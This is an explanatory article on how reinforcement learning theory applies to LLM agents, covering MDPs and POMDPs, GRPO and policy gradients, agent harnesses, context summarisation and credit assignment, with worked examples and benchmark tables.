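# Reinforcement Learning Theory and LLM Agents

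## What do reinforcement learning and LLM agent research each study?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent learns from reward. The agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. The agent has to learn by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards, because nobody shows it the right ones.

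Researchers who work on LLM agents study systems in which a large language model (LLM) uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task. An LLM is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Textbooks in the two fields cover mostly different topics. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) covers value functions, policy gradients, planning, multi-agent games and exploration, and gives language models one chapter of about 25 pages out of 200. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has chapters on tool use, document retrieval, assistants and simulated societies. Roughly speaking, RL theorists study how much reward an algorithm can guarantee, and after how many attempts, in any environment of a given type, while people building LLM agents want to know whether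 an agent will complete a particular task, such as fixing a bug. The fields overlap because RL has become a main method for training language models to act.

### A robot in a corridor

A toy example can illustrate most of RL's vocabulary. A robot starts on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, and moves one square left or right at each step. Square 5 holds a charger, and square 1 is the top of a stairwell. The attempt ends when the robot reaches either of these squares. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1, and every other move, including the one onto the stairs, earns 0.

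The *state* is the square the robot stands on, and the robot's *actions* are left and right. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose between them. Suppose for now that it tosses a fair coin. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, such as "on 3, went right; on 4, went left; on 3, went right; on 4, went right; arrived at 5, reward 1."

This corridor is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of decisions in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. What happens when the robot moves right from square 4 doesn't depend on how it got there. Here the probabilities are all 0 or 1, but the corridor would still be an MDP if the floor were wet and the robot's wheels sometimes slipped.

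With a worse sensor that cannot tell squares 2, 3 and 4 apart, the corridor becomes a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), in which the agent's observations only partly reveal the state. The robot can still work out its position by counting its moves if it always starts on square 3, but not if it starts on a random square. In Murphy's general set-up, the agent keeps an internal state, which can be as simple as a count of moves. It updates this internal state after each action and observation, and feeds it to the policy.

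A simpler version of the task is a *contextual bandit*, a one-step decision problem with a context, a choice and a reward. The robot sees its square, makes one move and receives one reward. It then starts again on a new square that doesn't depend on that move, so it has no later steps to plan for.

*Value* is the reward the agent can expect from a situation onward under a given policy. Under the coin-tossing policy, squares 2, 3 and 4 have values of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, because each square's value is the average of its two neighbours' values and the ends count as 0 and 1. *Advantage* is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation. Moving right from square 3 leads to a square with a value of 3/4, so that move has an advantage of 3/4 − 1/2 = +1/4. Moving left has an advantage of −1/4.

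So far, a robot that goes left once and then right three times collects the same reward as one that goes straight to the charger. RL usually penalises the delay with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying each reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, the direct route in two moves is worth 0.9 and the detour in four moves about 0.73.

### From advantages to new weights

For five squares, a table of probabilities would do as a policy. A language model's policy sits in billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training has to change all of them at once. *Policy gradient* methods do this by making actions more likely in proportion to their advantage. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, boils the family down to one line:

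Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

θ stands for the policy's weights, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy with those weights picks action a in state s. ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make a more likely. Ψ is a number for how good the action was. The update Δθ makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative. If Ψ is zero, the action has no effect on the weights. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") leaves out the step size, which the engineer sets.

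The logarithm comes from rewriting the slope of expected reward as an average. Expected reward is the sum, over possible actions, of each action's probability times its reward. Its slope with respect to the weights involves the slope of each probability, which equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. This makes the whole expression an average over actions the policy itself takes, so it can be estimated by letting the policy act and averaging the results. The rules of the environment do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the calculation and the robot doesn't need a map of the corridor.

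The algorithms differ in what they use for Ψ. The simplest choice is the reward at the end of the attempt. Suppose one weight controls the robot's first move, with left and right equally likely at the start, and the slope term is +1/2 for right and −1/2 for left. Out of eight typical attempts, three go right first and reach the charger, and each pushes the weight by +1/2. One goes left first but reaches the charger by luck, and it pushes the weight by −1/2, which is the wrong direction. The four failures don't change the weight, so the average push is +1/8. With the advantage as Ψ, a first move right pushes the weight by 1/2 × 1/4 and a first move left by −1/2 × −1/4, both of which equal +1/8. The average is the same, but every attempt now pushes the weight in the correct direction.

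Subtracting a baseline, usually the value, reduces noise. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) present this as part of REINFORCE, the 1992 policy gradient algorithm on which later ones build, but they still list noisy estimates among its weaknesses.

The training algorithm needs a way to estimate the value. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most associated with early chatbots, learns it with an additional large language model, which takes up memory and needs its own training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't need this additional model. It has the model being trained attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others.

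If a model attempts one maths problem four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward, which gives 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The variance is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The success therefore has as much weight in the update as the three failures combined.

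A rarer success is reinforced more strongly. With one success in eight attempts, its advantage would be about 2.65. When all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so GRPO depends on tasks that the model solves some of the time.

The probability that a language model gives a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it penalizes the good steps in a failed attempt along with the bad ones. Like PPO, GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, because large shifts make training unstable.

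GRPO is still used to train agents. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning 30b a3b*, the web page for a 2026 model, lists multi-step tool use and multi-turn conversation among the environments in which the company applied GRPO, along with maths, code and science.

### The loop and the harness

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model with one added component, in the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness is ordinary software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and context. The context is the text the model receives as input.

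Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The harness assembles a context from the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model outputs some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. The harness finds the call by its special markers, runs the command and appends the error message to the context. A full model output followed by the environment's response is one *turn*. On the next turn the model might open the file named in the error message, and on the turn after that edit a line and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on turns or tokens.

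The model retains nothing between calls. It can use information from turn 3 on turn 30 only because the harness put that information into the context again. If the context grows too long, the harness has to shorten or summarise it, and the agent loses any detail left out unless it looks it up again.

RL's terms carry over without much strain. The policy is the model's probabilities over its outputs. The state includes every file on the computer, of which the agent has observed only what its tools returned, so Zhang and colleagues model the situation as a POMDP. They also separate two sorts of output: plain text, which leaves the environment as it was, and actions, which fetch information or change something. The reward could be 1 if all the tests pass at the end. They contrast this with older training on human preferences, where the prompt is the only state, the whole response is one action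 and the episode is over after a single step. (Researchers dispute whether LLM training is really sequential in the sense that RL theory has in mind, which is the subject of the next section.)

### Agents by prompting and agents by training

The agent loop does not require RL. In *prompting*, a developer writes instructions for an existing model and connects a few tools, and can have a working agent the same afternoon. To correct the agent's behavior, the developer rewrites the instructions, adds a tool or changes the harness, but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

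An agent trained by RL runs the same kind of loop, but during training each trajectory receives a score, and a policy gradient method uses the scores to update the agent's weights. What the agent has learned then no longer depends on what is in its context.

van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that use feedback to adapt their action policy. A prompted agent meets that definition only in a loose sense. It reads the error message and tries something else, but the function from context to output is the same as before; only the context has changed. How well an agent can learn in this way is a question for RL theory, which would measure its *regret*, the reward lost over a period compared with always taking the best action.

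Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a trained agent. The company trained the model with RL on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. It varied the harness and the method for compacting contexts that had grown too long, so that the model would not depend on one set-up. On many tasks, the reward depended on both tests and a grader agent's judgment of how the model had approached the problem.

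In practice the two kinds overlap, since a developer who prompts a current model is usually prompting one that has already been through RL. RL also builds on earlier training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run of more than 100 million attempts during which, the company writes, its model Beam "organically developed" tool use, web browsing and the ability to break problems down. But the company had already trained Beam on software engineering and terminal use, and then on worked examples, so Beam may already have had some of the abilities that RL appears to have taught it.

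### How the fields met

For a long time, RL's best-known successes were in games. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Games suit RL well because the rules are fixed, a computer can play millions of rounds, and it is clear who won.

Nobody can write down a formula that scores how helpful an answer is, so researchers turned to *RL from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their judgement. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) takes OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 as the standard recipe. OpenAI first trained the language model to imitate answers that people had written. It then trained a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, and finally used PPO to train the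 language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. ChatGPT came out of this line of work.

The next step returned to rewards that a program can compute without a human judge, by checking the final answer to a maths problem or running code against tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, was trained with GRPO directly from the *base model*, the pretrained model from which RL starts, without human demonstrations. DeepSeek trained R1 itself in several stages, alternating imitation and RL. Once models trained in this way could also call tools, as OpenAI's o3 did in 2025, training could reward whole trajectories, and the LLM agent was an RL agent in a fairly literal sense.

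The amount of computing used for RL also changed. Lambert compares the RL training of three models with their *pretraining*, the initial phase of learning to predict text. The comparison is in GPU-hours, the number of specialised chips multiplied by the hours they were in use.

| Model | Pretraining (GPU-hours) | RL (GPU-hours) | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
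| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

The Beam row is the more reliable of the two recent ones. Reflection AI reports under four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 chips and four weeks of RL on about 10,500, so the ratio can be calculated from its figures. For Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab published only the duration of pretraining, so Lambert had to guess the number of chips, and the factor of four could be fairly inaccurate. The hours can't be compared across rows because DeepSeek used an older chip.

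As Lambert notes, GPU-hours also overstate RL's share of the actual calculations. They count a chip as busy however little arithmetic it does, and an RL run spends much of its time generating attempts one token at a time, which leaves a good part of the chip idle. Even so, RL went from a twentieth of pretraining's GPU-hours to more than pretraining's total in under two years, which is too large an increase for this to explain. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of a similar shift at the largest developers. In it, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while RL and the rest of post-training rise from 5% to 55%.

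Lambert describes RL at this scale as "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem" and says the learning signal comes mainly from how training data is chosen and constructed. Reflection AI's account of its own run fits that description. The company credits a system that ran 110,000 attempts at once and updated the weights in 12 seconds.

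## Does an LLM agent fit the formal models of reinforcement learning?

MDPs, POMDPs and contextual bandits all require a definition of a single action, and an LLM agent's action can be defined in several ways. Suppose an agent tries to repair a program in 10 turns and writes 200 tokens in each, or 2,000 in total. The harness then runs the program's tests, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. The agent has made one decision if the whole attempt counts as an action, 10 if each turn does, and 2,000 if each token does.

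| | One decision | 10 decisions | 2,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The task prompt | The computer's files and running programs, plus whatever the harness has stored | The prompt and all the text so far |
| Action | The whole attempt | One 200-token output, such as some reasoning and a tool call | The next token |
| Transition | The episode ends | The harness runs the tool call, files may change, and the model gets a new prompt | The token joins the text; after every 200th token, a tool result joins it too |
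| Reward | 1 or 0 | 0 for nine turns, then 1 or 0 | 0 for 1,999 tokens, then 1 or 0 |

The one-decision version is a contextual bandit. The 10-decision version follows *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents software for training existing agents with RL. It counts everything the model writes in a single call as one action and treats the prompt for that call as an observation of the state. The 2,000-decision version is the standard one for language models that answer without tools, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each of its components. Without tools, the transitions are deterministic because each chosen token is simply added to the text, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens.

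The number of decisions matters a great deal when rewards are discounted. With γ at 0.9 per decision, success on the 10th turn is worth about 0.39, but success on the 2,000th token is worth less than 10⁻⁹¹. Yang and colleagues note that γ is commonly 1 in token-level training, which is safe because every answer has a finite length.

The choice of description alone, however, doesn't change the training. In the policy gradient formula, the log-probability of a turn is the sum over its 200 tokens, and that of the attempt is the sum over its 10 turns. The tool results add terms too, but these don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. If every token gets the same score Ψ, the basic formula therefore produces the same update under all three descriptions. The updates differ only when the algorithm scores turn 3 differently from turn 7.

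### The argument that it is RL in name only

Much LLM training gives every token the same score. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that such training involves no meaningful sequential decision-making. They criticise the kind of training that produced DeepSeek's R1, in which a model answers a maths question in one go and a program checks the answer. They trace the problem to two assumptions.

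When a language model writes an answer, the state is only the text so far, and each token it picks is added to that text. By contrast, when a robot in a corridor moves right, its position changes, and on a wet floor it might end up somewhere else. Nothing outside the model intervenes as it writes, so picking 500 tokens one at a time amounts to picking one 500-token answer from the enormous set of possible answers.

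The other assumption is that every token gets equal credit for the reward, which arrives at the end, so the algorithm never estimates whether a half-finished answer was going well. Under both assumptions, the problem is a contextual bandit, where the prompt is the context, the whole answer is a single choice, and the checker returns a single reward.

Samineni and colleagues then simplify GRPO's objective. They drop the penalty for drifting away from a reference model, since earlier work had found it matters little. They assume each update is small enough not to hit GRPO's limit on changes in probability. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so they move it outside the sum over tokens. Because rewards are 0 or 1, all correct answers to a question share one positive advantage and all wrong answers share one negative advantage. Training on the simplified objective raises the probability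 of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones.

This closely resembles *filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model generates answers, a checker sorts them into correct and wrong, and the model trains on the sorted answers before generating new ones. The main remaining difference is that GRPO's weights change with the success rate, while the filtered method always uses 0.5 and −0.5.

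To test the resemblance, Samineni and colleagues trained small models with both methods, using five attempts per question. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Countdown, in which the model has to combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

| Model and test | GRPO | Filtered, correct and wrong answers | Filtered, correct answers only |
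|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

GRPO and the filtered method score similarly on GSM8K, including on a larger model, Qwen3-8B (92.1 and 91.5, respectively). Training the two Qwen-2.5 models only to lower the probability of wrong answers also worked on GSM8K, but the models scored 0 on Countdown.

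Samineni and colleagues call the overall performance comparable, but that description doesn't fit the 1.5B model's results on Countdown. The gap there was 5.5 points on about 1,000 test problems, which is larger than luck in the choice of problems would usually produce. The methods also diverged when the Llama-3.2-3B models trained on GSM8K were tested on MATH-500, which is harder. The filtered method, which is simpler, scored 49.4, while GRPO scored 34.0, below the model's score of 40.8 before training.

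The word "supervised" is also questionable here, because ordinary supervised training only imitates good examples, while the filtered method that comes closest to GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers. That makes it a policy gradient with Ψ set to +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure, so it could equally be called RL. The more substantial finding is that a model can improve a lot on these tasks without anyone working out which of its steps mattered.

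### Why the answers get longer

Models trained like R1 tend to write longer answers as training goes on. DeepSeek read this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. Samineni and colleagues attribute it mainly to how training divides the reward evenly among an answer's tokens, so that a wrong answer is penalized less per token when it is longer.

GRPO in its original form divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only about 0.0015 if it is 400. Long wrong answers therefore lose less probability per token than short ones, and the model drifts towards longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

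In the Countdown runs with the 1.5B model, the growth in length was mostly in the wrong answers, as this explanation predicts. Their average length fell at first and then rose substantially, both under GRPO and under the filtered method that uses wrong answers. Correct answers became only slightly longer. When the model was trained only on correct answers, wrong answers stayed about as long as correct ones.

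This is decent evidence about one small model on one puzzle, and it doesn't rule out that longer reasoning helps elsewhere. It is also separate from the bandit argument, because the bias comes from dividing by length, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits that division while still treating the answer as a single choice.

### Tool results break the first assumption

In the program repair example, the model writes a command to run the tests, and the next text in its context is an error message that it didn't write and often couldn't have predicted. The text so far is no longer the whole state, because unopened files also affect what happens next. The user may also change the request halfway through, or a colleague may edit the same file.

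Suppose the bug is equally likely to be in either of two files, the error message names the right one, and the agent has time to edit only one. An agent that had to write out all its actions in advance would succeed half the time, while one that runs the test and reads the message before choosing a file would always succeed. A bandit model cannot represent this difference, because the agent observes nothing between its choice and the reward.

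We can model an LLM agent's task as a bandit if the single choice is a complete plan, with an instruction for every possible tool result. We can do the same with any task that ends after a limited number of steps, including the robot's corridor on a wet floor, so we learn nothing about LLM agents in particular by doing this.

The second assumption is about the training method, and it often remains when the model is given tools. Luo and colleagues model an agent as a POMDP in which each model call is one action. Their algorithm, LightningRL, still scores this sequential task like a bandit, because it gives every action in a trajectory the same value, the final return. A search query on turn 1 and the answer on turn 5 get equal credit.

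Such a method can still learn, because updates based on the final reward are noisy but correct on average, as in the corridor example. Luo and colleagues report steady improvement on writing database queries, answering questions from retrieved documents and doing maths with a calculator. Their software also allows for finer credit assignment. The next section covers methods other researchers have developed to score turns separately.

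### The POMDP account

The surveys of RL for LLM agents use the POMDP as their formal model. Zhang and colleagues use it only for agents. They call training on single responses a "degenerate" MDP, even when a rule-based checker scores the response, so they agree with Samineni and colleagues about single-turn training. Zhang and colleagues define an agent's reward as one number for completing the task, smaller numbers for progress along the way, and 0 otherwise. In the program repair example, passing an extra test could count as progress. The agent's objective is the discounted sum of these rewards over the trajectory.

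In *A Brief Overview*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also describe the model as a policy in a POMDP. They add that memory lets the agent overcome partial observability by storing and retrieving earlier observations.

The formulas in both surveys are imprecise about what the agent's choice depends on. Cui and colleagues write the policy as π(a | s), a function of the state s, but the agent in a POMDP doesn't have access to s. Zhang and colleagues have the agent choose based on its current observation. If that were only the latest tool result, the agent would no longer have access to the user's request by turn 2. The observation has to be the whole prompt, including any history in it. The harness assembles this prompt, so it doesn't come directly from the environment.

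The POMDP is also more a description of agents than a source of methods. The algorithms that both surveys present for agents, such as PPO and GRPO, are the ones that developers already used for single responses.

### Is the harness part of the policy or the environment?

If the policy is the model's probabilities over its outputs, then everything else, including the harness, belongs to the environment. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adopt this view in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a rebuilt version of the software by Luo and colleagues. They define the hidden state as the state of the harness together with the state of the outside world. The harness builds a prompt, the model responds, and the training software records only these pairs of prompt and response.

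In older set-ups, the training software ran the agent loop. Each prompt was the previous prompt with the latest output and tool result added, so each attempt was one continuous text. A real harness may summarize the context or hand part of the job to a second agent, and either breaks the continuity. Even converting text back into tokens can break it. The model may have produced "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", while the next prompt contains it as "hav" and "ing". When He and colleagues trained a coding agent, only 36% of attempts remained continuous, and the average attempt was split into 2.4 training samples.

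Splitting an attempt into several samples can change the mean reward that GRPO subtracts as a baseline. Suppose one attempt succeeds and is split into three samples, while another fails and stays whole. The mean reward is 1/2 when averaged over attempts but 3/4 when averaged over samples. The higher mean gives the success a smaller positive advantage and the failure a larger negative one, even though the agent's behavior has not changed. Some training software averages over attempts and some over samples.

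He and colleagues favour averaging over attempts, but their own test only partly supports this. The agent's best score on held-out tasks was 35.0% with averages over samples and 33.1% with averages over attempts. The score rose to 38.2% only when they also gave every attempt equal weight in the update, regardless of how many samples it produced. The agent trained with both changes went from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects.

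One can also treat the harness itself as a policy. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the main model unchanged and trains a much smaller one to control what passes between the main model and the environment. The small model decides whether to pass on each item in the history in full, compress it or drop it. It also checks each action the main model proposes, and either lets it through or rejects it with a reason and a suggestion. It can reject an action only if it cites evidence from the history. In one case, the main model kept checking a patch indirectly until HarnessBridge rejected another such check and suggested running the actual test.

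For the small model, the main model is part of the environment. Wang and colleagues trained the small model to imitate successful runs instead of using RL, but the formal roles are the same. The table compares HarnessBridge with Terminus 2, a standard hand-written harness, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Main model | Tasks solved, Terminus 2 | Tasks solved, HarnessBridge | Input tokens per task, Terminus 2 | Input tokens per task, HarnessBridge |
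|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 30.3% | 33.7% | 2.31 million | 1.23 million |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 18.0% | 22.5% | 9.80 million | 0.91 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.9% | 53.9% | 9.41 million | 0.99 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.0% | 65.2% | 0.26 million | 0.19 million |

The token savings are large for most of these models, but the gains in success are small. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the improvement amounts to three of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model did slightly worse with HarnessBridge (60.2%) than without it (61.6%).

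With its weights unchanged, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 6.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in one hand-written harness and 19.1% in another. To predict what a deployed agent will do, we therefore have to treat the model and harness together as the policy. Someone training only the model can treat the harness as part of the environment, but then changing the harness changes the environment, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will still perform well. Under this definition, Thinking Machines Lab trains in many environments at once when it varies the harness during training.

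### What a shortened context can lose

An agent in a POMDP can't see the state, but it can record everything it has observed and done. This full history is always enough to choose the best action that the agent's information allows. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, call it sufficient "by construction", because it leaves nothing out. A harness that summarizes the history or drops parts of it loses this guarantee.

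RL theorists describe what the agent knows as a *belief*, the probability of each possible state given the history. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes how the belief changes when a summary replaces the history. The summary is made from the history alone, so it can't contain more information about the hidden state than the history does. The new belief is an average of the beliefs given by all the histories that could have led to the same summary.

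In the two-file example, suppose the error message named the second file but the summary records only that a test failed. The same summary could have come from a history in which the message named the first file. Unless the agent runs the test again, its belief goes back to 50–50, and so does its chance of editing the right file. If the lost detail was something the user mentioned once, the agent may have no way to recover it. The summary also isn't a state in the MDP sense, because what happens next depends on details it left out.

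A summary can also add errors. As *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out, the summary is the agent's only record of the period it covers, and the next summary builds on it. If a summary records that a test passed when no test ran, the agent will treat that as fact in later steps.

Most harnesses store the full history, but going back to it at every step would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) estimates that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Agents therefore usually carry the old summary forward.

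Tirmazi and colleagues also prove how long a summary has to be. They treat summarizing as a problem in which one person sees some data and sends a single message to another, who must then answer a question that the sender didn't know in advance. The length of the shortest message that keeps errors below a given rate is the problem's *one-way communication complexity*. They show that the smallest adequate summary has exactly this length, so known limits on message length also apply to agents' summaries, whatever prompt is used.

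They then tested a summarizing service that Anthropic offers to developers. They gave it a set of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was in the set. Answers based on its summary were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure for this kind of question, did much better at the same size. Ordinary agent work seldom depends on recalling thousands of arbitrary items, but the test shows that a deployed summarizer can preserve much less of the needed information than would fit in the same space.

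In other tasks, the agent can do without most of the history. RL theorists have long studied *state abstraction*, which merges states whose differences don't matter. A strict abstraction preserves all rewards and transitions, a looser one preserves the value of every action, and a still looser one preserves only the action that the policy picks. Chittepu and colleagues require less than any of these, only that a fixed agent succeed about as often with the shortened state as with the full history, even if it acts differently along the way.

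One study used a language model to propose and revise short programs that update the agent's state after each step, and kept the programs that worked. The best programs cut the agent's input by up to 71% on a text-based simulation of household chores and up to 57% on one of school science. The success rate rose by 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so there was no detectable loss. These results are for one agent on families of similar tasks, where past tasks can show which facts tend to matter. It is harder to predict which line of a log a coding agent will need.

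LLM agents also differ from the ideal agents of formal theory in that extra history can harm them. An ideal agent can ignore history it doesn't need, but language models reason less well as their input grows, an effect that Tirmazi and colleagues discuss as "context rot". A shorter context can therefore help even when it contains less information. Wang and colleagues varied how many recent turns HarnessBridge left untouched on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 56.9% of tasks with 10 turns, 61.3% with 50 and 58.0% with 100, differences small enough to be partly noise. HarnessBridge stores the raw history and shortens only the version that the main model receives, so its omissions aren't permanent.

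## How does training decide which steps of a long task deserve credit?

An agent that fails after 40 turns has usually done some things right. *Credit assignment* means working out which actions in a trajectory caused its result. It gets harder as tasks get longer, because the number of actions grows while the reward is often still one number at the end.

Suppose a search agent has three turns to answer a question. It finds a relevant document, opens it, then misreads a date and answers wrongly. Its chance of success was 0.3 before the first turn, 0.6 before the second and 0.8 before the third. If one of four attempts at the question succeeded, GRPO gives every turn of this failed attempt an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the good search less likely along with the misreading. Scoring each turn by how much it changed the chance of success instead gives +0.3, +0.2 and −0.8.

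| Turn | Value before | Value after | Difference | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the document | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.58 |
| Opens it | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.58 |
| Misreads the date | 0.8 | 0 (the reward) | −0.8 | −0.58 |

The differences add up to −0.3, which is the reward of 0 minus the initial value of 0.3. RL researchers call them *temporal differences* and have used them since the 1980s to spread a late reward over earlier steps.

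GRPO's updates are still correct on average, but the noise can take many attempts to even out. If a good search raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, an algorithm that uses only final results needs about 200 attempts with the search and 200 without it before the difference reaches two standard errors. Accurate values would show the difference after one attempt, but the algorithm has to estimate them.

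### Four algorithms on the same tasks

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) compared four algorithms on eight environments for LLM agents. Its version of PPO works on whole turns and estimates each turn's value with an additional model, the *critic*. The paper also proposed ReBN, which changes REINFORCE only by standardizing the returns over all the turns in a batch.

| Algorithm | Score for a turn | Result |
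|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | The reward from that turn onward | Good in most environments, but stalled on two versions of Sudoku |
| ReBN | The same, minus the batch mean and divided by the standard deviation | Clearly better than REINFORCE, and at least comparable with PPO and GRPO everywhere |
| PPO | An advantage estimated with the critic | Best return on the long Sudoku task, poor on Minesweeper |
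| GRPO | The whole attempt's reward, relative to other attempts | Good on three single-turn reasoning tasks, weaker on Sudoku and a number-guessing game |

PPO's results are mixed because its critic helps training when it learns accurate values but hurts it otherwise. GRPO avoids that risk by not using a critic, but it can't easily compare single turns. To score each turn against alternatives, it would have to run several continuations from every turn, and with four per turn, a ten-turn task would need over a million attempts.

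The multi-turn games on which GRPO did worst also give rewards for progress on each turn. GRPO adds these into one total for the attempt, while ReBN keeps them separate. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every turn in an attempt has the same return, so ReBN gives them all the same score, as GRPO does. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an algorithm shouldn't discard per-turn rewards, but it is less informative about tasks such as fixing a bug, which may not have them.

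Liu and colleagues also tested discounting, which GRPO can't use because it gives each attempt a single score. Their agent had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With a smaller discount factor γ, the agent used fewer turns and moved towards binary search, which never needs more than six guesses.

### Estimating values for turns and tokens

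A critic can estimate the value at every token of a long text, so a designer has to choose which changes in value matter. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how a critic's estimates varied within each of 2,048 attempts by a search agent. In the median attempt, differences between turns made up 89.5% of the variance, and differences between tokens in the same turn made up the rest. This is plausible, since new information mostly arrives with tool results. However, the data all come from one training run, and they describe the critic's estimates, which may be wrong.

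Their method, Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO), assigns credit to turns first. It takes the value difference δ for each turn and adds a fraction λ of the next turn's credit, working backwards from the end:

A(t) = δ(t) + λ · A(t+1)

In the three-turn example, the choice of λ makes a large difference.

| λ | Finds the document | Opens it | Misreads the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
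| 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.44 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.80 |

With λ at 0, a turn's credit depends only on the critic's estimates just before and after it. With λ at 1, the credit is the final reward minus the estimated value at the start of the turn, so errors in later estimates don't affect it, but all the bad luck that follows lowers it. Ren and colleagues got their best results with λ at 0.8. At that setting, even the good search gets slightly negative credit in this attempt.

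MPO then adjusts the credit of each token within the turn. It computes a local signal for each token from changes in the critic's estimates during the turn, subtracts the turn's average signal, and adds the result to the turn's credit. Suppose a turn has credit of −0.44 and three tokens with local signals of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The average signal is 0.2, so the tokens get −0.54, −0.54 and −0.24. Subtracting the average keeps the tokens' mean credit at −0.44, so the local signals only shift credit between tokens.

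Ren and colleagues tested MPO on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.1% of the questions after training with MPO, 40.9% with PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. Across all single-attempt search tests, MPO's lead over the best rival method ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 points.

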